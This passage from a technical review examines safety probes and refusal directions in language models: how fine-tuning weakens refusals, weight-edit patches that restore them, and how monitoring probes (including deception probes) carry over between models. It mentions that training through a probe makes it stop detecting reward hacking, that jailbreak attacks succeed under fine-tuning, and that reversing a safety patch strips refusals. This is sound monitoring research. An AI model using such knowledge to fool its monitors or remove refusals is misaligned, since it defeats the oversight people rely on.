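How a probe's score is used in training affects whether the probe still works afterward. If the score is only a penalty on each answer, training makes low-scoring answers more likely. If the gradient also passes through the probe, training can lower the score for the same text by changing the activations the probe reads. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe remained largely reliable in the first case but became much less accurate in the second, even when training had suppressed reward hacking. Refitting a linear probe restored detection.

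One way around the problem is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and have the probe read the copy's activations as it processes the new model's answers. The probe can't become outdated, because the copy never changes. In the harmfulness experiments by Fel and colleagues, rewards from a probe on a frozen copy reduced harmful answers more than rewards from continuously refitted probes did, at the same level of general usefulness. They also left harmfulness easier to detect in the trained model. As with Rakuten's separate Llama model, the drawbacks are that a second model must be run and that the probe can evaluate only the text of an answer.

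## Reusing a base model's safety direction on its fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuning can weaken both a model's refusals and the probes that monitor it, even when the training data is harmless. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained LoRA adapters for three chat models on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary instructions. They then tested the models on six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks. The average attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% for Llama-2-7B, from 6% to 71% for Llama-3-8B and from 19% to 69% for Qwen2-7B.

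Most of the damage appeared under jailbreaks. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Llama-2's average rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on the plain requests in AdvBench and from 1.05 to 4.49 on one type of jailbreak. Adding 100 deliberately harmful examples to the training data raised the overall attack success rate only slightly further, to 67%.

People who download a fine-tuned model often can't realign it. They may lack the computing power or suitable safety data, and they may not know how the model was made. But they can usually get the aligned model it came from, so several methods compute a safety direction once from that original and use it to strengthen refusals in its descendants. This can work only if the descendants still respond to the direction.

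### Evidence that the direction moves

Du, Fan and colleagues recalculated the refusal direction during training and measured its cosine similarity with the starting direction. It drifted in all three models, and much of the drift came in the first of ten passes through the data. The deeper layers drifted most in the two Llama models, and the middle layers in Qwen. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports the largest drift in the middle and late layers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that directions related to harmfulness turned by an average of 54 degrees after fine-tuning on harmful data. A defence used during training reduced this to 20 degrees.

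To test whether the drift causes the loss of refusals, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept activations near their original positions along the refusal direction. A strong penalty early in fine-tuning reduced Llama-2's attack success rate afterward from 61% to 20%, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. This is good evidence that the penalty protects something refusals depend on. But the penalty restrains the activations as well as the direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction's drift itself causes the loss of refusals.

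In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction from one model works in another. They used the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which had no training to follow instructions, and two models built separately from it: Meta's Instruct version and a fine-tuned version called Tulu. The table shows the share of 100 harmless prompts that each model refused after the researchers added a refusal direction.

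| Source of the direction | Pretrained model | Tulu | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Tulu | – | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct | – | – | 100% |

They conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from a pretrained model to its successors, although truthfulness directions transferred with almost no loss. However, a pretrained model has had no safety training, so this result is weak evidence about directions from an aligned original. The Tulu direction is a closer comparison. It worked almost as well in the Instruct model as that model's own direction, although neither model descends from the other.

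The Tulu direction was less effective when removed from the Instruct model's activations. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 36%, whereas removing the model's own direction reduced them to 1%. The two directions therefore have overlapping effects but are not interchangeable.

The training method also affects the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three pretrained models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: imitation, imitation with written reasoning, and learning to prefer good answers to bad ones. In all three models, each method produced a direction that differed from the pretrained model's and from those the other methods produced. The direction from imitation with written reasoning differed most. Preference learning used fewer prompts, so the data may explain part of its difference.

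### Why a direction can turn and still work

The pretrained model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the refusal directions of both Tulu and Instruct, but adding it made Tulu refuse 85% of harmless prompts and Instruct only 8%. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to the effect of reusing a direction, as it was for the probes that Tsatsos tested.

The angle between the original's and the descendant's refusal directions is computed from activations at one layer, but the effect of steering depends on the later layers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the later layers make refusal more likely as the first number rises. The original's refusal direction is (2, 0). Fine-tuning changes the earlier layers, so the descendant's own difference of means is (1, 1.73), which is 60 degrees away. Adding the original's direction to the descendant's activations still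 raises the first number by 2, but adding the descendant's own direction raises it by only 1. The original's direction therefore works better in the descendant than the descendant's own.

If fine-tuning had also made the later layers respond only to the second number, the original model's direction would have had no effect. The angle would still be 60 degrees, so measuring it can't distinguish the two cases.

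*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after fine-tuning remain highly aligned, but this does not show that the refusal direction is preserved, because that direction is often a small difference between two large vectors. Suppose the average activation is (100, 2) for harmful prompts and (100, 0) for harmless ones, so the direction is (0, 2). If fine-tuning changes the harmful average to (102, 0) and leaves the harmless one the same, the old and new harmful averages have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but the direction becomes (2, 0), at a right angle to the old one.

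### SPECTRA's weight edit

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that builds the base model's refusal direction into a fine-tuned descendant's weights. It edits the matrices that attention and feed-forward blocks use to write to the residual stream.

For each such matrix $W$, the builder first runs harmful prompts through the descendant and records the matrix's outputs. A standard decomposition finds the directions in which these outputs are largest. The matrix $\Pi$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along those directions and discards the rest. If $r$ is the original's refusal direction, the edited matrix is

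$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top} \Pi W$$

For an input $x$, the unedited output is $h = Wx$. Multiplying the edited matrix by the same input gives

$$W'x = h + \alpha\, r\,(r^{\top} \Pi h) = h + \beta r, \qquad \beta = \alpha\, r^{\top} \Pi h$$

The edit therefore steers the output along $r$, with a strength $\beta$ that depends on the input. Suppose $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\alpha = 0.5$, and $\Pi$ keeps only the first number. A harmful prompt that produces the output (10, 2) gets $\beta = 0.5 \times 6 = 3$, which changes the output to (11.8, 4.4). A harmless prompt that produces (1, 5) gets $\beta = 0.3$, so its output changes only to (1.18, 5.24).

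An output of (−10, 2) would get $\beta = -3$, and the edit would push it away from refusal. Unlike ordinary steering, the edit only strengthens the signal already there.

The proof doesn't guarantee that harmless prompts get a small $\beta$. Harmful and harmless prompts share grammar and much of their vocabulary, so their outputs can lie along many of the same directions. Chhabra and colleagues describe the edit as low-rank, but in their experiments $\Pi$ kept between half and three-quarters of the available dimensions. The edit's effect on harmless prompts therefore needs to be measured for each model.

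### The original's direction or the descendant's own

Chhabra and colleagues ran a simpler version of the edit, without $\Pi$, on a medical descendant of Llama-2-7B-chat to choose a direction and a layer. The standard search for a refusal direction led to layer 14 in the original model and layer 13 in the descendant. They tried each model's direction at both layers, along with the difference between the two directions as a control.

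The table shows attack success rates in percent. In the sampling attacks, the attacker changes how each word of the model's output is selected, with or without the usual chat formatting. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters to add to a request so that the model complies.

| Direction | Layer | Plain requests | Sampling attack, chat format | Sampling attack, no format | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
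| None | – | 0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
| Original's | 13 | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| Original's | 14 | 1 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 20 |
| Descendant's | 13 | 0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 25 |
| Descendant's | 14 | 1 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 27 |
| Difference | 13 | 3 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 4 |
| Difference | 14 | 1 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 18 |

The original's direction at layer 13 gave the best results overall, with large improvements on the two attacks that had worked most often. But the sampling attack with chat formatting succeeded slightly more often after every edit, and every edit at layer 14 let through 1% of plain requests. The control did as well as the best edit against GCG but worse on everything else. Its success against GCG is less surprising given that it contains the original's direction with a minus sign, and the sign makes no difference because the formula uses the direction twice.

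To find the reason, Chhabra and colleagues measured the signal that layer 13 wrote along each direction. It was about a quarter weaker in the descendant than in the original because earlier layers were passing on a weaker signal. Layer 13's own weights accounted for almost none of the loss. They also found that at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, an edit with the original's direction responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, while an edit with the descendant's direction barely distinguished them.

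This supports the idea that a descendant can still respond to its original's direction, but the better result could come from the token position rather than the model that supplied the direction. The search took the original's direction from the last token of the prompt and the descendant's from four tokens earlier. Testing an edit with the descendant's direction from the last token would have separated these explanations, but Chhabra and colleagues did not do this. They also made the comparison on only one model.

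### Protection against attacks

The full method worked much better on some descendants than on others. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before and after the edit. GPTFuzz and TAP are automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite a prompt. The last column covers harmful requests in the model's own field, such as medicine.

| Descendant | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
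| Llama-2, medical | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7 | 36 → 0 | 20 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Chhabra and colleagues searched for new attack strings against the edited models, which makes the GCG results stronger evidence than a fixed list of attacks would. But GCG still succeeded more than 40% of the time on the law and finance versions of Llama-2. The three Llama-2 descendants had already refused every plain harmful request in the test, so their weakness showed only under attack or on requests in their own field. The comparison also leaves out the aligned originals, so it doesn't show how much of the lost safety the edit restored.

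With SPECTRA, false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points for the weight edit by Abu Shairah and colleagues and 62 points for conditional steering. Such a large rise suggests that the conditional steering was badly set for these models, so the comparison probably overstates SPECTRA's advantage. Chhabra and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

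Most scores on general and specialist tests changed by less than 4 points. The largest drop on these tests was 5 points, for the finance version of Gemma-2 on yes-or-no reading questions. In a test of longer conversations, the same model's score for remembering instructions fell from 29% to 13%, although other models improved on that measure.

SPECTRA reuses the base model's direction, but the builder still has to search each descendant for the right layer. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned the strength and the rank of $\Pi$ for their models.

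### One patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, remove this work by building one patch from the aligned original and adding it unchanged to every descendant. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the patch adds

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

where $v$ is a safety direction of length 1. This multiplies the part of the output along $v$ by $1 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an output that extended 5 units along $v$ now extends 6. The patch has the same form as a LoRA adapter, so an operator can attach and remove it with standard software. The main version uses a separate direction for each layer, and computing these took one or two minutes on a single graphics card for a small model.

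Han and Takahashi tested the patch on 14 models from two small families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. These were the two aligned originals, 11 public fine-tunes, and the pretrained Llama model from before safety training. They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts and kept about 40% of the prompts for scoring. The benchmarks cover four areas: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better.

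| Models | Safety | Cyber | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama, eight others | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Llama, eight others with patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen, four fine-tunes | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
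| Qwen, four fine-tunes with patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

On Llama, the other models scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, and the patch raised their scores by 8.5 points. Their average over the four areas was 4.2 points lower than the original's, and the patch raised it by 2.3, which Han and Takahashi describe as recovering 55% of the gap. On Qwen, the average was 7.7 points lower and the patch raised it by 2.8, a recovery of 36%.

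"Recovery" overstates the result, because most of the gains were not in the areas where the models had lost most. The Llama models lost most in general ability, where they fell 9.5 points, and the patch restored none of it. The Qwen fine-tunes lost most in accepting harmless requests, where they fell 20.1 points, and the patch lowered that score by another 1.9 points. Most of Qwen's gain came from refusing to help with cyberattacks, where the patched models scored well above the original.

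The trade-off can be much worse. Another version of the patch, which used one direction for all layers at full strength, raised Qwen's cyber score by 26.8 points but lowered its acceptance of harmless requests by 21.8 points and its general ability by 12.8.

The loss of safety was also uneven. Two of the eight Llama models account for about four-fifths of the net loss: the pretrained model, which is not a descendant of the aligned original, and a fine-tune trained on content-safety data, which lost 14.2 points. The remaining six lost an average of about 1.3 points, and the Qwen fine-tunes lost none on average. One Llama model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost 1.9 points, so the test may miss some real damage. Han and Takahashi told every model in its system prompt to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden part of the difference.

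### Which models the patch helped

The patch raised the four-area average for five of the eight Llama models and lowered it for the other three. The angle between refusal directions did not predict which models improved. The content-safety model's average rose the most, by 6.5 points, although its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 with the original model's, an angle of about 80 degrees. Another model's average fell by 1.8 points despite a similarity of 0.98.

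The measurement is also unstable. For several models, choosing a different layer or averaging over a different number of tokens changed the similarity by about 0.5. Reports of marked drift are therefore compatible with reports of successful reuse, and an operator can't use the similarity to decide whether to apply a patch.

The prompts used to build the patch also mattered. Han and Takahashi computed the direction by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts, many of which came from tests of over-refusal and general ability. For two models on which the patch had worked badly, they replaced these prompts with ordinary instructions. The average change rose from −1.8 to +0.5 points for one model and from +0.2 to +2.8 for the other. Both models then accepted more harmless requests than they did without a patch, although the second lost 3 points of its safety gain. The new prompts may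 help other models less, because Han and Takahashi chose these two for their poor results.

### Disagreement among the judges

Three language models judged each answer, and the majority vote set its label, but all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. When Han and Takahashi rescored the Llama answers with one judge at a time, the safety gain was 12.1 points with one judge and −0.1 with each of the other two. For the small Qwen models, the gain was 3.5 points by majority vote, but −3.0, +2.0 and −22.0 with the single judges. The single-judge comparisons left out two Llama models and one Qwen model, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences.

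Some labels also conflict with the text of the answers. In one case, the label changed from compliance to refusal after the patch, although both answers began by explaining that malware authors could do what the user had asked about. Han and Takahashi describe the sizes of their gains as "directional" evidence, but given the disagreement, even the direction of the safety effect is uncertain for the small models.

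### Larger models

Han and Takahashi also tested the patch on four descendants of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B, with $\lambda$ raised to 0.4. The table shows the average change in points.

| Family | Safety | Cyber | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

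The safety gain for the 27-billion-parameter models is more credible than those for the small ones, because all three judges found an improvement. But it came with a larger loss on harmless requests, and the overall average fell slightly. These models also show side effects on general ability more clearly, since the original version of the smallest Llama model scored only 16.9 there and had little room to fall.

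### Comparison with SafetyLock and RESTA

Two earlier methods also apply one safety correction to many descendants. SafetyLock takes safety directions from the original model and adds them to a descendant's activations while it runs. RESTA changes the descendant's weights. It first trains an unsafe copy of the original model, then subtracts the copy's weights from the original's and adds part of the difference to the descendant's. For example, if a weight is 5 in the original and 3 in the unsafe copy, the difference is 2. At a strength of 0.5, RESTA adds half of that, so a descendant's weight of 4 becomes 5.

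Han and Takahashi ran both methods on the eight Llama-3.2-1B models, with the same prompts and judges.

| Method | Safety | Cyber | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

RESTA matched the new patch on average, improving safety less but accepting more harmless requests. SafetyLock did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, where Han and Takahashi say it cut harmful responses from about 60% to below 1%. The developers ran those tests on models they had fine-tuned themselves, not on a mixture of public ones. Han and Takahashi also kept each method at one fixed strength, so tuning might have reduced SafetyLock's side effects.

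Separate tests in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* suggest that RESTA offers only partial protection. On a Llama-2 model that had undergone harmless fine-tuning, RESTA reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 49%, still far above the original model's 6%. It also lowered reasoning accuracy from 66.0% to 64.2%.

Han and Takahashi tested the Safety Direction Adapter on fixed prompts and did not run attacks such as GCG against the patched models, so these comparisons don't measure how well it resists a determined attacker. They also built the directions from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and scored the patch on the rest, so the gains may be smaller on requests from other sources. Subtracting the patch instead of adding it can remove refusals, so they plan a controlled release. For high-risk uses, they recommend testing each descendant with and without the patch before deciding whether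 to release it.

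## New versions and other model families: can a probe be carried over?

A fine-tuned descendant usually keeps the layers and width of the original model, so an old probe can at least run on it. A new version or a model from another family may have a different shape, and then an ordinary probe won't run. Even if the shapes match, the probe's scores can be worthless.

Bakker and Louizos trained linear probes on multiple-choice questions in either Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B and ran them unchanged in the other model. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Half of the probes predicted which option the model was about to choose, and the other half which option was correct. The average AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing, whereas probes of this kind averaged 0.97 on the models they were trained on. The worst result was 0.20, which means the probe ranked the answers mostly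 backwards. Probes for unsafe answers averaged 0.50.

### Describing an input by its angles to other inputs

Bakker and Louizos propose running a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, through both models. The probe then uses a new input's distance from each anchor instead of the input's activation. The idea is that these distances stay the same even when the two models' coordinates differ, just as a town's distances from known cities stay the same on two maps with different grids.

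If $g(x)$ is a model's activation for input $x$, and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the probe reads the $k$ angles

$$R(x) = \big(\theta(g(x), g(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \theta(g(x), g(a_k))\big), \qquad \theta(u, v) = \arccos \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose model A gives a harmless anchor the activation (1, 0), a harmful anchor (0, 1) and a new prompt (3, 4). The new prompt is 53 degrees from the harmless anchor and 37 degrees from the harmful one. A simple anchored probe flags this prompt because it is closer in angle to the harmful anchor. Model B has the same activations, rotated by 90 degrees, so the three become (0, −1), (1, 0) and (4, −3). The angles are still 53 and 37 degrees, and the probe still flags the prompt. An ordinary probe that subtracts the first number from the second would score the prompt 1 in model A and −7 in model B.

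Angles also stay the same if every number doubles, but they change if only some numbers do. If model B instead doubled just the first number, the activations would be (2, 0), (0, 1) and (6, 4). The prompt would then be 34 degrees from the harmless anchor and 56 degrees from the harmful one, and the probe would miss it. Dingeto's small models differed by both rotation and this kind of stretching, so we can't expect anchors to cancel every difference between real models.

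Models also differ in depth, so it is unclear which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. Bakker and Louizos avoid the question by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles. For Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 131,072 numbers, but with 300 anchors the probe takes only 300 angles as input. They do not rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the angles.

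To move a probe, the operator runs the anchors through the new model once and stores the results. This requires access to the activations of every layer, but no labels or training.

### Results on six familiar models

Bakker and Louizos used a pool of six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For the safety task, each model answered prompts from BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The probe had to predict that label from the activations of the model that wrote the answer. A separate pool of four models solved problems from MATH, and the probe used the first 128 tokens of each solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

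The table gives AUROCs. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose one source model for each target by testing every candidate's probe on the other models in the pool, without using labels from the target.

| Task | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Moved, average source | Moved, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
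| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer, ToxicChat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Anchoring only slightly reduces a probe's performance on its own model, and the moved probes do far better than guessing. For the Llama and Mistral pair, the average on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.48 to 0.94. The 0.94 combines an easy task, predicting the option the model was about to choose (0.99), with a harder one, predicting the correct option (0.89).

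Guessing already gives 0.5, so Bakker and Louizos report how much of the performance above 0.5 remains after the probe is carried over. This is (0.864 − 0.5) / (0.949 − 0.5), or 81%, on BeaverTails and 90% on ToxicChat. Together these give their headline figure of about 85% for safety. That figure is for an operator who has labelled data from five other models to select the source. An operator with only one old model should expect the average source's result, which was 69% on BeaverTails and 84% on ToxicChat.

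Probes from a single source model can also do much worse than average. A BeaverTails probe moved from Llama to Mistral reached 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama reached only 0.429. Mistral's probes transferred worst of any in the pool, although probes from other models worked well on Mistral.

The safety task is also a limited test of portability because Llama Guard takes only text as input, so an operator could run it on any new model's answers without transferring a probe. The anchored probe's advantage here is that it takes less compute to run. It would be more valuable for a property that a text classifier can't detect, such as deception, which Bakker and Louizos did not test.

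### Small models, large models and updates

Developing a probe on a small model would save a lot of computation if the probe then worked on a large one. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model itself. A probe trained on the larger model and applied to the smaller one reached 0.505.

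The small model's probe worked much better on the large model than on the small one, where it reached only 0.682. The task was to predict the correct answer, and a model that often lacks the relevant knowledge can't represent that answer clearly. Across the pool, the more questions a model answered correctly, the better other models' probes worked on it, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly, and every probe moved to it scored close to chance, although a probe trained on it did well. These results concern general knowledge, so they don't establish that a safety probe can be moved from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one with equally little loss.

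Anchored probes also degraded less than ordinary probes when the model was fine-tuned. In the refusal-training tests mentioned earlier, anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012 in AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B, while ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081.

Cancelling rotations probably doesn't explain this. In these tests, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchor activations from the original model. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, running the anchors through the updated model should have helped, but for the six-layer probes it had little effect or made the results worse.

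On the 7-billion-parameter model, anchored probes that read one layer at a time were less stable than ordinary probes in all four fine-tuning settings and under one of the two forms of quantization. The benefit may therefore come from combining layers, but Bakker and Louizos did not test an ordinary probe on combined layers after fine-tuning.

### Failures on unfamiliar models

Bakker and Louizos then held their probes fixed and tested them on models from outside the pool. The table shows the AUROC of the transferred probe, followed by the AUROC of an anchored probe trained on the new model.

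| Task | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, six question sets | 0.902 / 0.926 | 0.936 / 0.955 | 0.944 / 0.959 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.792 / 0.951 | 0.630 / 0.856 | 0.575 / 0.852 |
| Unsafe answer, ToxicChat | 0.876 / 0.896 | 0.726 / 0.869 | 0.669 / 0.731 |
| Correct solution, MATH | – | – | 0.524 / 0.787 |

The probes for correct options transferred to all three models with little loss. The safety probes did well only on OLMo with ToxicChat, and they lost most of their value on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The mathematics probe was almost useless on GPT-OSS-20B, although a newly trained probe showed that the information was present.

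The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these newer models rarely gave unsafe answers. GPT-OSS did so for 1.5% of the prompts, or about three in a test set of 200. ToxicChat had around twenty unsafe answers, so its result is more trustworthy. Even a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached only 0.731 on ToxicChat, so part of the weakness comes from a fainter signal rather than from transferring the probe.

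That explanation doesn't apply to the mathematics result. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, and Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may have contributed. But the probes for correct options worked on the same model, so its architecture doesn't always prevent anchoring from working.

### Why only labels reveal the failure

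Suppose a new model writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them unsafe, and a probe carried over from another model flags 100. Perhaps 40 of the flagged answers are unsafe if the probe works well, but only about 5 if it flags answers at random. The operator sees 100 flags in both cases, and can tell whether the probe works only by checking which answers were unsafe.

Bakker and Louizos looked for a sign, measurable without labels, that a moved probe would work poorly. They measured how closely the angles between anchors in one model matched those in the other, but this had a correlation of only 0.15 with the moved probes' AUROC. Other measures of similarity gave mixed results. The distance from new inputs to their nearest anchor was somewhat informative when the dataset changed, but did not predict performance reliably. A model's accuracy on the questions predicted how well probes worked after being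 moved to it, but measuring accuracy also requires labels.

The loss is also larger than the AUROC suggests when few false alarms are tolerable. At a false positive rate of 10%, anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails answers on their own model and 63.5% when transferred from a selected source. On ToxicChat, recall fell from 66% to 53%.

The bell-curve model used earlier for stale probes predicts a drop of about this size. An AUROC of 0.949 corresponds to a separation of 2.3 standard deviations, and 0.864 to 1.55. Recall should fall from 85% to 61% with a threshold that flags 10% of safe answers, and from 49% to 22% with a stricter one that flags 1%. AUROC understates much of this loss because it averages over all thresholds, including lenient ones where both probes catch nearly everything.

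These recall figures also depend on setting a new threshold on the new model. The scale of the angles can differ between models, and small neural networks used as probes were particularly sensitive to this. Their average AUROC after being carried over was 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on ToxicChat. It rose to 0.765 and 0.780 when Bakker and Louizos rescaled the angles using the new model's anchors, which again needed no labels.

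### Learning a map between two models

Another approach is to learn a translation from one model's activations to the other's. Sadeghi and Becker did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts through each pair of models and fitted a matrix and an offset that predict one model's activation from the other's. They used no labels for the property of interest.

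Probes and steering vectors carry over from model A to model B in different ways. If the models' activations satisfy $h_A \approx M h_B + c$, a probe with coefficients $w$ in A has coefficients $M^\top w$ in B, as in Duan's repair for fine-tuned models. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it needs a map in the other direction, from A to B.

Suppose model B's activations are the same as model A's, except that the first number is doubled and the second is halved. The direction (1, 1) in model A then becomes (0.5, 2) as a probe and (2, 0.5) as a steering vector. An input with activation (4, 2) in model A scores 6. In model B its activation is (8, 1), and the translated probe gives 4 + 2 = 6 again. Using the translated steering vector as a probe would give 16.5.

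For truthfulness and sentiment, the translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance in all twelve combinations of property and model pair. Translated steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the probes in eleven of the twelve combinations. Sadeghi and Becker describe the difference as a tendency because nine combinations were inconclusive under the criteria they had set in advance. The maps also fitted the test texts less well than the neutral texts, which may account for part of the loss in steering.

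Here too, AUROC makes the probes look better than they are. The translated probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between the two groups.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned similar maps between two sizes of the same model, training the maps in both directions together so that each would undo the other. A probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Vectors that make a model answer in another language, when transferred between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Chen and colleagues did not test other model families.

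Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also move interventions between models. According to Bakker and Louizos, the method fits a separate map for every pair of models.

Unlike anchors, learned maps can correct for stretching. They can also transfer steering vectors between models. But they need more data and must be fitted separately for each pair of models, while anchors need only one pass over a few hundred examples. Both approaches kept roughly 85% of the performance above chance, but they were tested on different tasks and models, so we can't conclude that they work equally well.

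### Rift: deception across model families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) applied anchors to deception, which a text classifier can't easily detect. Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B each answered questions about 24 facts honestly and also gave false answers as part of a fiction game. Nyoma took activations from one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, described each activation by its cosine similarities to 48 neutral prompts, and trained probes to separate lies from honest answers.

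Probes moved to another model family had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. These probes may have been responding to the wording of the fiction game, so Nyoma added a second format, in which the model had to bluff a user into believing something false. When both the format and the model family changed, the mean AUROC was 0.821.

Prompt length was a bigger problem. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with filler until the lengths matched. Probes transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but those involving Phi-3 failed or gave reversed results. The AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe scored padded honest prompts as more deceptive than lies. The filler affects Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the filler itself. Either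 way, a prompt feature unrelated to honesty can overturn the result.

The models lied only when instructed to, as in Kumar's experiments, so the probes may partly detect a request to mislead. Rift covers 24 facts and three small models, so it is a promising pilot but not evidence that a deception probe can protect a new model.

Nyoma also proposes a measure that needs no moving, because it is calculated afresh in each model. Residual rank is the share of the activations' variation, measured by singular values $\sigma_i$, that lies outside the eight main directions:

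$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

In three chat models, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question in all 92 pairs. This test requires an honest answer for comparison. Average values for honest answers ranged from 0.117 in Phi-3 to 0.198 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a threshold set on one model would not suit another. Longer prompts also raise the residual rank. Lies still had a higher residual rank in all 20 pairs tested with padding, but the padding repeated a single word, which probably adds less variety to the activations than a real instruction of the same length.

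### Do capable models come to resemble each other?

Moving a probe can work only if the two models organise inputs in similar ways. Huh and colleagues gave a reason to expect this in 2024, when they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture and training data. If that is right, moving probes should become easier as models improve.

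*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity between models' representations rise with model width and depth, even without real agreement. After correcting for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another, but the distances between them did not match. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) also favours local measures, because global ones give the hypothesis limited support.

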